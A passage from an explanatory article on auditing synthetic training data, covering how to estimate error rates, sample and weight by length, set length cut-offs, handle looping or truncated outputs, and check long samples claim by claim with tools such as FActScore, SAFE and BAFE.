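| Yang, EntiGraph | Researchers | Sentences | About 70 | 5.6% | 1–11% |

These rates count different things, so they can't be used to rank the datasets by accuracy. EntiGraph's rate is the lowest, but it is measured per sentence. At that rate, if errors were independent, 94 percent of documents with 50 factual sentences would contain at least one unsupported sentence.

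The automated checker also flagged 1.8 percent of real web documents, far fewer than the synthetic ones, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain its results. Its narrow intervals account only for random variation in which documents were sampled. They would be just as narrow if the checker missed half of the errors, as two judge models did with the factual errors the clinician found in the medical data.

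An audit result also applies only to the audited version of the data. The clinician rejected 10 of the 60 medical items for faults of all kinds, including ambiguous questions. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues then changed their pipeline to prevent these faults, so the 10 percent in the table does not apply to their final dataset.

A team can also underestimate a dataset's error rate by checking the wrong unit. *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inspected 100 synthetic office tasks by hand, each with attached files and a scoring rubric of about 15 items. It judged 99.8 percent of the rubric items valid and found two wrong. But 15 of the 100 tasks were impossible to complete from the instructions and files, and in five the files were inconsistent with one another. One task mixed specifications for graphics processors with data on Bitcoin-mining chips.

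### Error rates by length

Few published audits of synthetic data break their results down by length. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, come close. They had small models rewrite hospital notes, then used Gemini 2.5 to split the results into claims and compare them with the originals. They reported separate figures for notes whose originals had more than 2,000 words:

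| Model | Notes | Claims per note | Claim error rate | False or unsupported claims per note (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 68 | 9.7% | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Long originals | 101 | 9.6% | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | All | 105 | 2.8% | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | Long originals | 186 | 4.1% | 8 |

The claim error rate was flat for one model and rose by almost half for the other, but in both cases the long notes had more errors because they contained more claims. The check covered only a small set of notes, and a single model both split the notes into claims and judged them.

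The average note has several errors, so the sample error rate is probably close to 100 percent at every length and can't distinguish a good set of notes from a bad one. The claim error rate is more useful for samples this long.

Teams that have the teacher write long samples in pieces risk more errors. When the models in the same experiment rewrote each note in chunks of about 150 words, they kept more of the original detail, but the claim error rate rose to 13.2 percent for Llama and 6.2 percent for Mistral. Often the model lacked context that was in another chunk and filled the gap with something plausible.

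The evidence from MeditronFO that long examples contain more errors depends on which model judges them. About 2 percent of its training examples have more than 4,096 tokens, and most of these belong to a set of invented patient cases. Gemini 3.6 Flash flagged factual errors in 26 percent of the patient cases it checked, compared with 5 to 14 percent in the other three sets. Gemma-4-31B flagged only 8 percent of the patient cases, within its range for the other sets. Even if the higher figure is right, length may not be the reason, because the patient cases had no answer key and so skipped a filter that removed many multiple-choice questions.

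Formatting errors can also increase with length. For *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025), a model labeled people, places and other entities in article abstracts of up to 300 words, along with the relations between them. The number of failed checks correlated strongly with text length. Most failures were unparseable output or mismatched labels, and the team shortened its input texts partly for this reason.

### Random selection and margins of error

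The simplest way to estimate a dataset's sample error rate is simple random sampling, in which every sample has the same chance of selection. The share of flawed samples among those checked is the estimate for the whole dataset. The first 100 rows of a file are a poor substitute, because the generator may have generated the data one topic at a time, and those rows may all cover the same topic.

Hosen calculated the confidence intervals with the Wilson formula, which is more reliable than the usual textbook formula when an audit is small or errors are rare. If *k* of *n* checked samples are flawed, *p* = *k*/*n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the limits are

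[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If 11 of 40 sampled answers are flawed, the confidence interval for the dataset's error rate is 16 to 43 percent. If 110 of 400 are flawed, it is 23 to 32 percent, so checking ten times as many answers makes the interval about a third as wide. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as the team checks only a small part of it. A random sample of 40 answers gives about as precise an estimate for a dataset of two million answers as for one of 6,000.

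An audit that finds no errors puts only an upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding no flawed samples among *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a team that finds no errors can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The bound is about 7.5 percent for 40 clean samples, 3 percent for 100, and 1 percent for 300. Showing that fewer than one sample in a thousand is flawed takes about 3,000 clean samples.

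### Sampling by length

A simple random selection contains few long samples. If the length tail is the longest 5 percent, an audit of 100 samples will include about five from the tail. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the dataset into bands, here by length, and drawing at random within each. The estimate for the whole dataset weights each band's error rate by the band's share of the samples:

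overall rate = sum over bands of (samples in band ÷ samples in dataset) × (error rate in band)

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 samples in three bands, and a team checks 100 from each:

| Length band | Samples in band | Flawed among 100 checked | Estimated flawed samples in band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8,000 | 4 | 320 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 12 | 180 |
| Long | 500 | 30 | 150 |

The estimate for the whole dataset is 650 flawed samples, or 6.5 percent. Auditing only the long band would give an estimate of 30 percent, and pooling the three audits without weighting them would give 15 percent (46 flawed samples out of 300). The long band has by far the highest error rate but contains less than a quarter of the flawed samples, so discarding it would leave an estimated 500 of them in the dataset.

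The 6.5 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 3.2 points either way. Nearly 90 percent of the variance behind this margin comes from the short band, because it makes up four-fifths of the dataset and the team checked only 100 of its 8,000 samples. Other ways of dividing the same 300 checks give slightly smaller margins:

| Division of 300 checks | Short | Middle | Long | Margin for the whole dataset |
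|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 100 | ±3.2 points |
| Simple random sampling | About 240 | About 45 | About 15 | ±2.8 points |
| In proportion to band size | 240 | 45 | 15 | ±2.7 points |
| Chosen for the smallest margin | 206 | 64 | 30 | ±2.6 points |

Stratifying by length therefore barely improves the precision of the overall estimate, and checking equal numbers from each band makes it slightly worse. The reason to stratify is to get a usable estimate for the long band. With 30 flawed samples out of 100, the interval for that band is 22 to 40 percent, whereas with five out of 15 it would be 15 to 58 percent.

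In the MeditronFO audit, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues drew 200 examples from each of four sets and weighted their overall figures by set size. Gemini 3.6 Flash flagged 5, 9.5, 14 and 26 percent of the sampled examples in each set for factual errors. The plain average is 13.6 percent, but weighting by size gives 9.7 percent, because the set with the highest rate has only 4.5 percent of all examples.

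### Counting by token and by claim

An error rate per sample gives every sample the same weight, but training usually gives longer responses more weight. The model normally learns from every token of a response, so a response of 2,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 200 unless the training code adjusts for length.

Suppose the three bands of the invented dataset also differ as follows:

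| Length band | Tokens per sample | Claims per sample | False claims in the 100 checked samples | Claim error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 10 | 4 | 0.40% |
| Middle | 600 | 30 | 14 | 0.47% |
| Long | 2,000 | 100 | 45 | 0.45% |

The long band has 5 percent of the samples but 29 percent of the tokens. As a result, 13.5 percent of all tokens are in flawed samples, about twice the sample error rate. Most of these tokens are harmless, because most claims in a flawed sample are true.

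To estimate the claim error rate of the whole dataset, the team scales up the counts of false claims and total claims in each band, then divides the false claims by the total. This gives about 755 false claims out of 175,000, or 0.43 percent. A long sample is more than seven times as likely as a short one to be flawed, but its claims are almost as accurate.

Whether a team samples sentences or whole documents also affects how much each document counts toward the estimate. In the EntiGraph check, every sentence had the same chance of selection, so a document with 100 sentences had ten times the influence of a document with ten. That suits a team that wants to know how much of its text is wrong, but a team deciding which documents to keep should sample whole documents.

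### Reading the longest samples

Length-tail review, which means deliberately checking the longest samples, finds flawed samples quickly. In the invented dataset, a reviewer finds about 30 flawed samples in 100 long ones, compared with six or seven in 100 random ones.

The advantage mostly disappears when the reviewer counts reading time instead of samples. The 100 long samples have 45 false claims in 200,000 tokens, or about 22 per 100,000 tokens. The 100 short samples have four in 20,000 tokens, or 20 per 100,000. Reading the long samples first finds noticeably more errors per hour only if the claim error rate rises with length, as it did in the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, or if long samples have faults of their own, such as contradictions between distant passages.

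A better argument for reviewing the longest samples is that the review can serve as a worst-case test. Suppose long samples are at least as likely to contain errors as short ones. If a team checks 100 random samples from the longest group and finds no errors, the error rate in that group is probably below 3 percent, and under this assumption so is the rate in the rest of the dataset.

How likely a sample is to contain errors can depend more on its subject than its length. A team that screens long samples should therefore also check a random selection from the shorter length bands, since these samples are quick to read.

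If the longest samples have many errors, the team knows that those samples need work but still does not know the error rate of the whole dataset. A 30 percent error rate in the longest 5 percent of samples is consistent with an overall rate anywhere from 1.5 percent, if all the other samples are correct, to well above 30 percent.

Few teams publish what they find in their longest samples. Hosen, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues all describe their audits in some detail, but none gives a separate error rate for the longest samples. Many teams may review these samples informally and never write up the results. In interviews for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), practitioners said they scrolled through generated data and asked whether it made sense and followed the instructions. One inspected examples every few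 weeks. The practitioners found it hard to stay consistent when different team members reviewed the data, and they described validation as a constant bottleneck.

*When2Call* was more systematic. It compiled a checklist of every error seen in early versions of the data, then checked 50 samples of each type against it in each later round. A team could add the longest samples as one more type. For the result to be useful to others, the team would have to report the length cutoff, how many samples it checked, how many were flawed and how it defined a flaw.

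### Deciding whether to accept a batch

A team that generates data in batches may want a yes-or-no decision on each batch instead of an estimate. It can set an acceptance limit, which is the largest number of flawed samples it will tolerate among those it checks. If the team checks *n* random samples from a large batch with a true sample error rate *p*, and the limit is *c*, the probability that the batch passes is

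sum over *k* from 0 to *c* of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. The table gives the probability for three possible rules:

| True sample error rate | 100 checked, at most 2 flawed | 100 checked, none flawed | 200 checked, at most 4 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 37% | 95% |
| 2% | 68% | 13% | 63% |
| 5% | 12% | 0.6% | 3% |

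If the team checks 100 samples and accepts a batch when at most two are flawed, it will accept most batches with a 1 percent error rate and reject most with a 5 percent rate. A limit of zero lets fewer bad batches through, but it also rejects nearly two-thirds of the 1 percent batches, which wastes a lot of work if every rejection means generating the data again. Checking 200 samples and allowing four flawed ones separates good batches from bad ones better, but doubles the reading. No rule based on a few hundred samples can reliably distinguish a 1 percent rate from a 2 percent rate.

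These probabilities assume that reviewers catch every flawed sample. If they miss half, a batch with a 5 percent error rate looks like one with 2.5 percent, and its chance of passing the first rule rises from 12 to 54 percent.

The limit has to match how the team selects samples. If the invented dataset were a single batch, it would pass the first rule about 4 percent of the time with 100 random samples, and almost never with 100 samples from the long band. A team that reviews only long samples should either set a higher limit for them or accept that it will reject batches with a low overall error rate.

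The team should also settle the rule, and what counts as a flaw, before anyone starts reading. Hosen's two counts of the same 40 answers differ by more than 12 points, which is enough to change many decisions. After a rejection, the team should find and fix the cause before generating another batch, because repeated attempts raise the chance of accepting a bad one. If every batch has a 5 percent error rate and a 12 percent chance of passing, a team that keeps generating batches until one passes has a 47 percent chance of accepting one within five attempts.

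## Setting a length cut-off and judging what it removes

A team that rejects a batch has to generate it again. It can instead keep the batch and act only on samples longer than a cut-off. It then has to decide how to compute the cut-off, what to do with the samples above it, and how much sound material it is willing to lose.

### Computing the cut-off

The simplest rule is a fixed cap. In *SmurfCat at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Rykov, Shishkina and colleagues (2024) discarded synthetic samples of more than 200 tokens. They were training a program to detect hallucinations in definitions, translations and paraphrases, which are usually short, but some of the text from their teacher model, Llama-2-7B, ran to 1,024 tokens. A single-sentence paraphrase hundreds of tokens long is almost certainly faulty, so a cap was justified for this task. The cap and several other filters together reduced the data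 from 103,262 samples to 36,092.

A length cap that suits one task can be useless for another. A 200-token cap would remove most worked explanations and many ordinary answers to open questions. The same token cap also allows different amounts of text for different models, because models split text into tokens differently, especially in languages other than English.

*Human or Synthetic?* took its length limits from human-annotated datasets, in which people had compared pairs of responses. It counted how many of their samples fell into each length range, then filtered the synthetic samples to match that distribution. After filtering, the synthetic conversations were on average as long as the human-annotated ones, but the synthetic summarization samples were still 13 percent longer on average.

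Matching lengths exactly can remove much of the synthetic set, because it cuts samples of every overrepresented length, not only the longest ones. Suppose the human-annotated samples are 50 percent short, 40 percent medium and 10 percent long, while the synthetic ones are 25 percent short, 50 percent medium and 25 percent long. To match these proportions without generating more text, a team would have to discard half the synthetic set, keeping every short sample but only 40 percent of the medium ones and 20 percent of the long ones.

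A cut-off can also come from the synthetic lengths themselves. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, used the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the samples from the median length:

cut-off = median + α × MAD

The team chooses α, and a smaller value removes more samples. For example, if nine samples have 120, 150, 180, 200, 220, 260, 300, 450 and 2,000 tokens, the median is 220. The sorted distances from the median are 0, 20, 40, 40, 70, 80, 100, 230 and 1,780, so the MAD is 70. With α = 1, the cut-off is 290 tokens, which removes three samples. With α = 2, the cut-off is 360, which removes two. With α = 4, it is 500, which removes only the 2,000-token sample.

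The mean and standard deviation work poorly here because a very long sample inflates both. The nine lengths have a mean of 431 tokens and a standard deviation of 562, so a cut-off at the mean plus three standard deviations would be about 2,118 tokens and would keep the longest sample, which has 2,000. The median and the MAD would stay the same even if that sample had 16,000 tokens.

Huang and colleagues used α = 1 by default, which is stricter than it may look. Half of all samples lie within one MAD of the median, by definition. If lengths are spread symmetrically, a quarter of the samples are therefore above the cut-off. Lengths usually have a long upper tail, which puts even more samples above it. The table compares a bell curve with a skewed distribution (a lognormal one) in which 5 percent of samples are more than five times as long as the median:

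| α | Removed, bell curve | Removed, skewed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 9% | 22% |
| 3 | 2% | 15% |
| 7 | Almost none | 5% |

The strict default suited Huang and colleagues, who wanted to teach a model to reason more briefly. A team that wants to remove only extreme lengths needs a much larger α. It could instead remove the longest 5 percent of samples, but this would remove the same share of every dataset, even one whose longest samples are all fine.

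### What the longest samples contain

Some outputs are long only because the model got stuck repeating itself. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, trained models to recall stored facts more reliably. By the end of training, 14 percent of one model's answers to questions about a set of stories reached the length limit. Typically the model answered near the start, then kept repeating an explanatory sentence. One 1,741-word answer contained the same sentence 23 times.

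In a test on facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for, 18 percent of a model's answers had more than 1,000 words. Yamamoto and Kawahara examined 300 of these long answers and found that 95 percent of the sentences repeated one or two sentences. One sentence about a player's years in a national team appeared 113 times.

Looping was associated with lower accuracy in one test but not in the other. On the stories, 44.5 percent of the answers that hit the limit were correct, compared with 60.0 percent of the others, counting only answers in the required format. The model usually gave its answer before it began to loop, so the repetition probably didn't cause the mistakes. It may have been more likely to loop on questions it couldn't answer. In the test on changing facts, 98.8 percent of the very long answers were correct, about the same as for all answers, so a loop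 doesn't always come with a factual error.

These were answers from trained models, not training samples, but models that generate training data also loop. Huang and colleagues gave programming problems to a range of open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and capped each output at 16,384 tokens. Of the 3,298 outputs that reached this limit, 86 percent contained the same long run of text at least 20 times. Some of the rest looped less regularly.

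Other outputs reach the limit while the model is still working, so they may not contain an answer. This happens more often on hard problems. One 7-billion-parameter model hit the limit on 17 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, and on 53 percent of those in LiveCodeBench, a harder one. Removing these outputs therefore makes the dataset easier on average, unless the team generates replacements.

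A team can find both faults without a length cut-off. Generation software usually records whether the model stopped by itself or reached the limit. If nobody kept the record, a cluster of samples at exactly the same length strongly suggests that they reached the limit. A missing final period is weaker evidence because some complete texts also lack one, as *Human or Synthetic?* notes of the summaries in its human-annotated data.

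The paper's filter for loops discarded any document in which a sequence of five words appeared more than twice. That works for short conversations but risks discarding accurate long documents, because a phrase is more likely to recur in a longer text. An accurate article on Canadian law could easily contain "the Supreme Court of Canada" three times. The share of sentences that repeat an earlier sentence is a fairer measure for long samples.

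Most of the remaining long samples are long because the prompt required a long answer, such as a comparison of several things or a detailed explanation. Some contain false claims and many do not, and neither a repetition check nor a length limit distinguishes the two.

### Discarding, truncating and reviewing

Discarding a sample removes everything else in it along with its errors, and can change what the dataset covers. In the MeditronFO data, most samples over 4,096 tokens are invented patient cases, so a limit at that length would mainly remove those cases.

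Truncating a sample means cutting it at the limit and keeping the beginning. Training software often does this automatically when a sample exceeds the maximum length, so a team can truncate its data without intending to. If false claims are spread evenly through the text, truncating the long samples in the invented dataset from 2,000 to 600 tokens reduces false claims per 100 samples from 45 to about 14. But the truncated samples often end before the conclusion.

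Truncation can also interfere with how a model learns to stop. Each response normally ends with a special token, but a truncated sample either lacks this token or has it in the middle of a sentence. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that, in early runs, their method made the model less likely to produce the token after an answer, and most outputs then repeated themselves up to the length limit. They had not truncated anything, but the result is a good reason not to train on many samples with missing or misplaced end tokens.

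Truncation works best on samples that loop. If a sample is sound until it starts repeating itself, a program can delete the repeats and add the proper ending.

Sending long samples for review keeps the accurate ones, but it takes time. The 500 longest samples in the invented dataset contain a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute takes about 50 hours, not including time to check facts.

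A team can also replace a long sample with a shorter one. Huang and colleagues generated three answers to each problem and kept the shortest correct one. This keeps some problems that a length limit would otherwise remove, but the length filter they applied afterwards still dropped any problem whose shortest correct answer was too long.

### How well length predicts an error

*The Illusion of Progress* compared length with more sophisticated detectors of hallucinated answers, using a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. These are the averages over three sets of short questions:

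| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten answers to the question | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Eigenscore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy measures how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning, while Eigenscore measures how much they differ in the model's internal representations. Eigenscore correlated so strongly with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral) that a team using it may just be filtering by length in a more complicated way.

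Only the first row applies directly to a finished dataset, because the other detectors need several answers to each prompt. The test also favored length as a detector, because the prompts asked for brief answers, so a long answer already suggested an error, and because refusals counted as hallucinations. Length should predict errors less well in a dataset where some prompts ask for a sentence and others for an essay, unless the team compares samples with similar prompts.

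Huang and colleagues compared the lengths of failed and successful solutions to a single programming problem, generating 10,000 solutions with each of three models. For the smallest model, failed solutions had a median of 9,489 tokens of reasoning, compared with 8,296 for successful ones. On an easier problem, failed solutions averaged 2,037 tokens and successful ones 850. Part of the difference arises because a solution that reaches the length limit usually fails for being unfinished.

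Length can also look like a good predictor of errors because of how researchers built the test. *The Illusion of Progress* found the same pattern in HaluEval, a benchmark in which ChatGPT wrote the false answers on request and the correct answers came from existing datasets. A length rule may do well there just by separating ChatGPT's style from that of the older answers. Rykov and colleagues ran a similar risk when they fine-tuned separate versions of Llama-2-7B to write correct and incorrect text.

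Length can be a misleading sign of factual errors, as it was in Yamamoto and Kawahara's multiple-choice pairs. A model had written the rejected responses, which averaged 135 words against 61 for the preferred ones and were longer in 98 percent of pairs. Length would therefore have identified the model-written responses almost perfectly, but it was a poor guide to whether they were correct. About two-thirds of them were factually correct, and these averaged 134 words, compared with 146 for the wrong ones.

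Automatic labels can have the same flaw. Many studies mark an answer as wrong if it shares too few words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens always failed this test, whether or not they were accurate.

A team that tests its length rule with planted errors should therefore change facts in existing samples without changing the samples' length, as Zhao and colleagues did with Harrison Ford's date of birth.

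### What a cut-off does to the example dataset

In the invented dataset of 10,000 samples, discarding the 500 longest removes about 150 of the 650 flawed samples, together with 350 sound ones. That leaves 500 flawed samples among 9,500, or 5.3 percent. Discarding the middle band as well gives a lower rate but costs far more:

| Samples discarded | Flawed removed | Sound removed | Tokens removed | Sample error rate left | Claim error rate left |
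|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 6.5% | 0.43% |
| Longest 500 | 150 | 350 | 29% | 5.3% | 0.42% |
| Longest 2,000 | 330 | 1,670 | 54% | 4.0% | 0.40% |

Ranking the samples by length band gives an AUROC of 0.68, and *The Illusion of Progress* reports about the same value for answer length. Even with a predictor of that strength, 70 percent of the samples a cut-off removes can be free of factual errors.

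The claim error rate hardly changes, because the long samples contain many true claims as well as more false ones. If the team wants to reduce the share of false statements in the training data, this cut-off barely helps and removes more than a quarter of the text. No length limit can bring the sample error rate much below 4 percent, because that is the rate among the short samples.

Reviewing the longest 500 samples gives a slightly better result than removing them all, and it discards far fewer samples. If reviewers found all 150 flawed samples in that group and discarded only those, 5.1 percent of the remaining 9,850 samples would be flawed, and the 350 sound ones in the group would stay.

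### Training with and without the longest samples

*Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) kept only the longest samples instead of removing them. It fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 samples with the longest responses in Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of 52,000 instructions and responses. Judge models preferred its responses to those of models trained on more carefully curated data, including 1,000 examples that people had chosen for quality and a subset of Alpaca that ChatGPT had rated highly.

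Most Alpaca responses are only a few sentences long, so the longest thousand were mostly fuller answers. The judges also compared overall quality without checking each claim, and model judges tend to favor longer answers. But length alone doesn't determine their preferences. In *Human or Synthetic?*, models trained on the length-filtered conversations wrote answers averaging 82 tokens, while models trained on one of the human-annotated datasets averaged 288, and the judge preferred the shorter answers at equal training budgets.

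Huang and colleagues tested several values of α on MathQA-Python, a set of mathematical problems that a model solves by writing a program. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on its own reasoning and varied only the strictness of the length filter:

| Length filter | Problems solved | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 1,191 |
| α = 2 | 74.4% | 1,071 |
| α = 1.5 | 74.2% | 918 |
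| α = 1 | 73.5% | 878 |
| α = 0.5 | 72.8% | 836 |

The trained model's answers became clearly shorter, but the changes in accuracy are too small to interpret. With 1,883 test problems, each score has a margin of error of about two points. Another table in the paper gives 74.6 percent for what appears to be the same unfiltered training, which would turn the small gain at α = 2 into a small loss. The safest reading is that the model did not need the long samples for these problems. Removing them is useful if the aim is to save money, and Huang and colleagues report that their full method cut training time by 30 to 50 percent.

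On harder problems, removing long samples did real damage. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned models on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to about 500,000 difficult mathematical problems. Every solution reached the right answer, but many branched often, meaning that the model kept starting new approaches without following them through. Li and colleagues measured branching by the share of steps with words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively". They then removed different fifths of the data and retrained the models. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

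| Model and length limit in testing | Full data | Longest 20% removed | Most branching 20% removed | Least branching 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 57.4% | 54.5% | 59.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 tokens | 49.5% | 44.4% | 51.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 tokens | 54.9% | 48.4% | 58.0% | 54.5% |

Removing the longest fifth of solutions lowered the scores by 2.9, 5.1 and 6.5 points compared with using the full data. The scores were also 4.9, 6.8 and 9.6 points lower than when the solutions that branched most were removed. The two rules removed largely different solutions.

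Removing the fifth of the data with the least branching lowered scores by at most one point, so having less data doesn't explain the loss. A more likely reason is that the longest solutions belong to the hardest problems. On MATH500, the easiest of the five tests, scores changed by less than 1.5 points, while on problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, they fell by 7 to 12 points. Huang and colleagues' problems needed far less reasoning, which may be why their model's scores fell so little.

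None of these experiments measured factual accuracy. Li and colleagues counted correct final answers, Huang and colleagues ran the programs, and *Long Is More for Alignment* relied on judges' preferences. The two sets of reasoning data contained only solutions that had passed a check, so few wrong answers were left for a length limit to remove. The results show what a team can lose by discarding long samples, but not how many false statements doing so would keep out of the trained model.

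### Choosing a cut-off from reviewed samples

A team should deal with loops and unfinished outputs directly before choosing a cut-off. Otherwise these faults make all long samples look worse than they are, and the cut-off removes sound answers along with the broken ones.

The team can then review a random selection from each length band and compare the error rates. Let *f* be the share of flawed samples in a band, *h* the harm that a flawed sample does in training and *g* the good that a sound one does. Discarding the band helps only if *f* × *h* is greater than (1 − *f*) × *g*, or

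*h* ÷ *g* > (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

In the invented dataset, 30 percent of the long samples are flawed, so discarding all the long samples helps only if a flawed sample does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a sound one does good. This break-even ratio is 7.3 for the middle band, where 12 percent are flawed, and 24 for the short band. The confidence interval for the flawed share of the long band is 22 to 40 percent, which gives a break-even ratio between 1.5 and 3.5.

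The purpose of the data gives a rough idea of *h* and *g*. In medical advice, a wrong dose could easily outweigh several good answers. In a set of long moral discussions, a wrong date in the background matters little, and the long samples may be the most valuable. If the ratio is close to break-even, reviewing the long samples is usually better than discarding them.

A team that tries many cut-offs on the same reviewed samples will tend to pick one that looks good partly by chance, so it should test its choice on newly drawn samples. The most useful are those just above the proposed cut-off, because a slightly higher one would keep them. A band in which 30 percent of samples are flawed might have a rate of 15 percent at its lower end. Removing samples there discards about 5.7 sound ones for each flawed one, so a team willing to lose at most three should raise the cut-off.

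## Checking a long sample claim by claim with software

Reading the 500 longest samples in the invented dataset would take a person about 50 hours, not counting fact-checking. Software can check a long sample for a few cents to 50 cents. Most such software follows the procedure that Min and colleagues introduced with FActScore. The procedure splits the text into claims, retrieves evidence for each, and uses a verifier, usually a language model, to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

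### From a sentence to a verdict

The invented response about the Eiffel Tower contained this sentence: "It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930, when the Empire State Building overtook it." A program would check it in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into two claims: "It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930" and "The Empire State Building overtook it in 1930."
2. Make each claim understandable alone by replacing "it" with "the Eiffel Tower".
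3. Search for evidence on each claim, such as an encyclopedia article about the tower.
4. Judge each claim. The article names the Chrysler Building as the one that overtook the tower in 1930, so it supports the first claim and contradicts the second.
5. Combine the verdicts. With the response's other four claims, five of six are supported.

Splitting can turn a true claim into a false one. If the program drops "until 1930" from the claim that the Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure in the world until 1930, it may check whether the tower is the tallest now. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of France's population, which it puts at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding the overseas departments. The number alone is misleading, but if the claim includes the date and the exclusion, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. The paper's method scores the number, the date and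 the exclusion separately, so a wrong year makes only one of the three parts wrong.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, list requirements for splitting a sentence into claims. The sentence must imply every claim, the claims together must cover everything checkable in it, and each claim must make sense on its own. Their splitter first identifies relations such as cause and time so that the claims preserve them. These precautions help, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

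An unresolved reference can make a claim impossible to check. Zhao and colleagues describe a model-written biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that yielded the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford". The verifier can't check this without knowing which film it refers to. Even if the claim names the film, *The Devil's Advocate*, FActScore marks this true claim as unsupported because it consults only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, which doesn't give the film's director.

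Missing evidence can change the results more than the quality of the text does. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked biographies with VeriScore, which uses web search, then checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article. Measured precision fell by about 20 points because the articles supported only two-fifths of the claims supported by the web results.

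The verifier also needs the date for which a claim should be true. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, studied questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media and found that 46 percent had answers that could change over time. If visa rules change, for example, a training sample that was correct when the teacher wrote it can be wrong when the team checks it a year later.

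Trivial claims can give a bad sample a high score. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating that Biden is a human. The splitter can also inflate the score by extracting trivial claims from ordinary text, such as that California exists. *Core* avoids both problems by counting only claims that are informative and not repeated.

True but irrelevant claims are harder to remove. When Amatya and colleagues used a model to filter them out, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general requests. The filter was right about only 55 percent of the claims it removed, so the real drop is probably smaller.

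The number of claims also affects how well the verifier works. Using the same verifier, Magomere and colleagues compared FActScore's splitting method, which produced an average of 23 claims per text, with their own, which produced eight. Their method raised macro-F1, a score that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight, from 65.5 to 71.8 percent. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) found that the best claim size depends on the verifier. One small model's confidence was highest when each claim contained two facts instead of one. A team should therefore test its splitter and verifier together.

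### The cost of checking 10,000 samples

Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore with SAFE and with BAFE, which they built for their experiments on length. SAFE rewrites each claim to stand alone, removes irrelevant claims and by default runs five Google searches for each remaining claim. BAFE first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page, then rewrites only the claims that the page doesn't support and runs one Google search for each.

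Three people with full access to the internet judged 786 claims from biographies, and the researchers compared each method's verdicts with the majority vote. The last two columns of the table scale their costs and times up to 10,000 samples:

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Minutes per response | Cost for 10,000 | Time for 10,000, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
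| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.021 | 0.7 | $210 | 5 days |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.493 | 28.7 | $4,930 | 199 days |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.067 | 7.2 | $670 | 50 days |

A team can shorten these times by checking many samples at once. With 50 running in parallel, SAFE would take about four days and BAFE about one day. The cost depends on the number of claims, so short answers should cost less to check than these biographies, and very long samples should cost more. Checking only the longest 500 samples with BAFE would cost about $34 if each had as many claims as a biography.

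BAFE is the best of the three on this evidence, but the test suited it because the human judges could use the whole web, while FActScore consults only Wikipedia. A team that runs its own comparison should also have its human judges find their own evidence. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators relied mainly on the verifier's own search results, and according to the paper, this may partly explain why they agreed with it.

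A checker can also have high agreement and still miss many false claims. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of their method on a set of sentences, about four-fifths of which were supported. It classified 79 percent of the sentences correctly but caught only 16 percent of the unsupported ones. A second search on the doubtful parts raised the share caught to 52 percent, but overall accuracy rose only to 82 percent. The agreement figures for SAFE and BAFE therefore don't show how many false claims either would catch in a training set.

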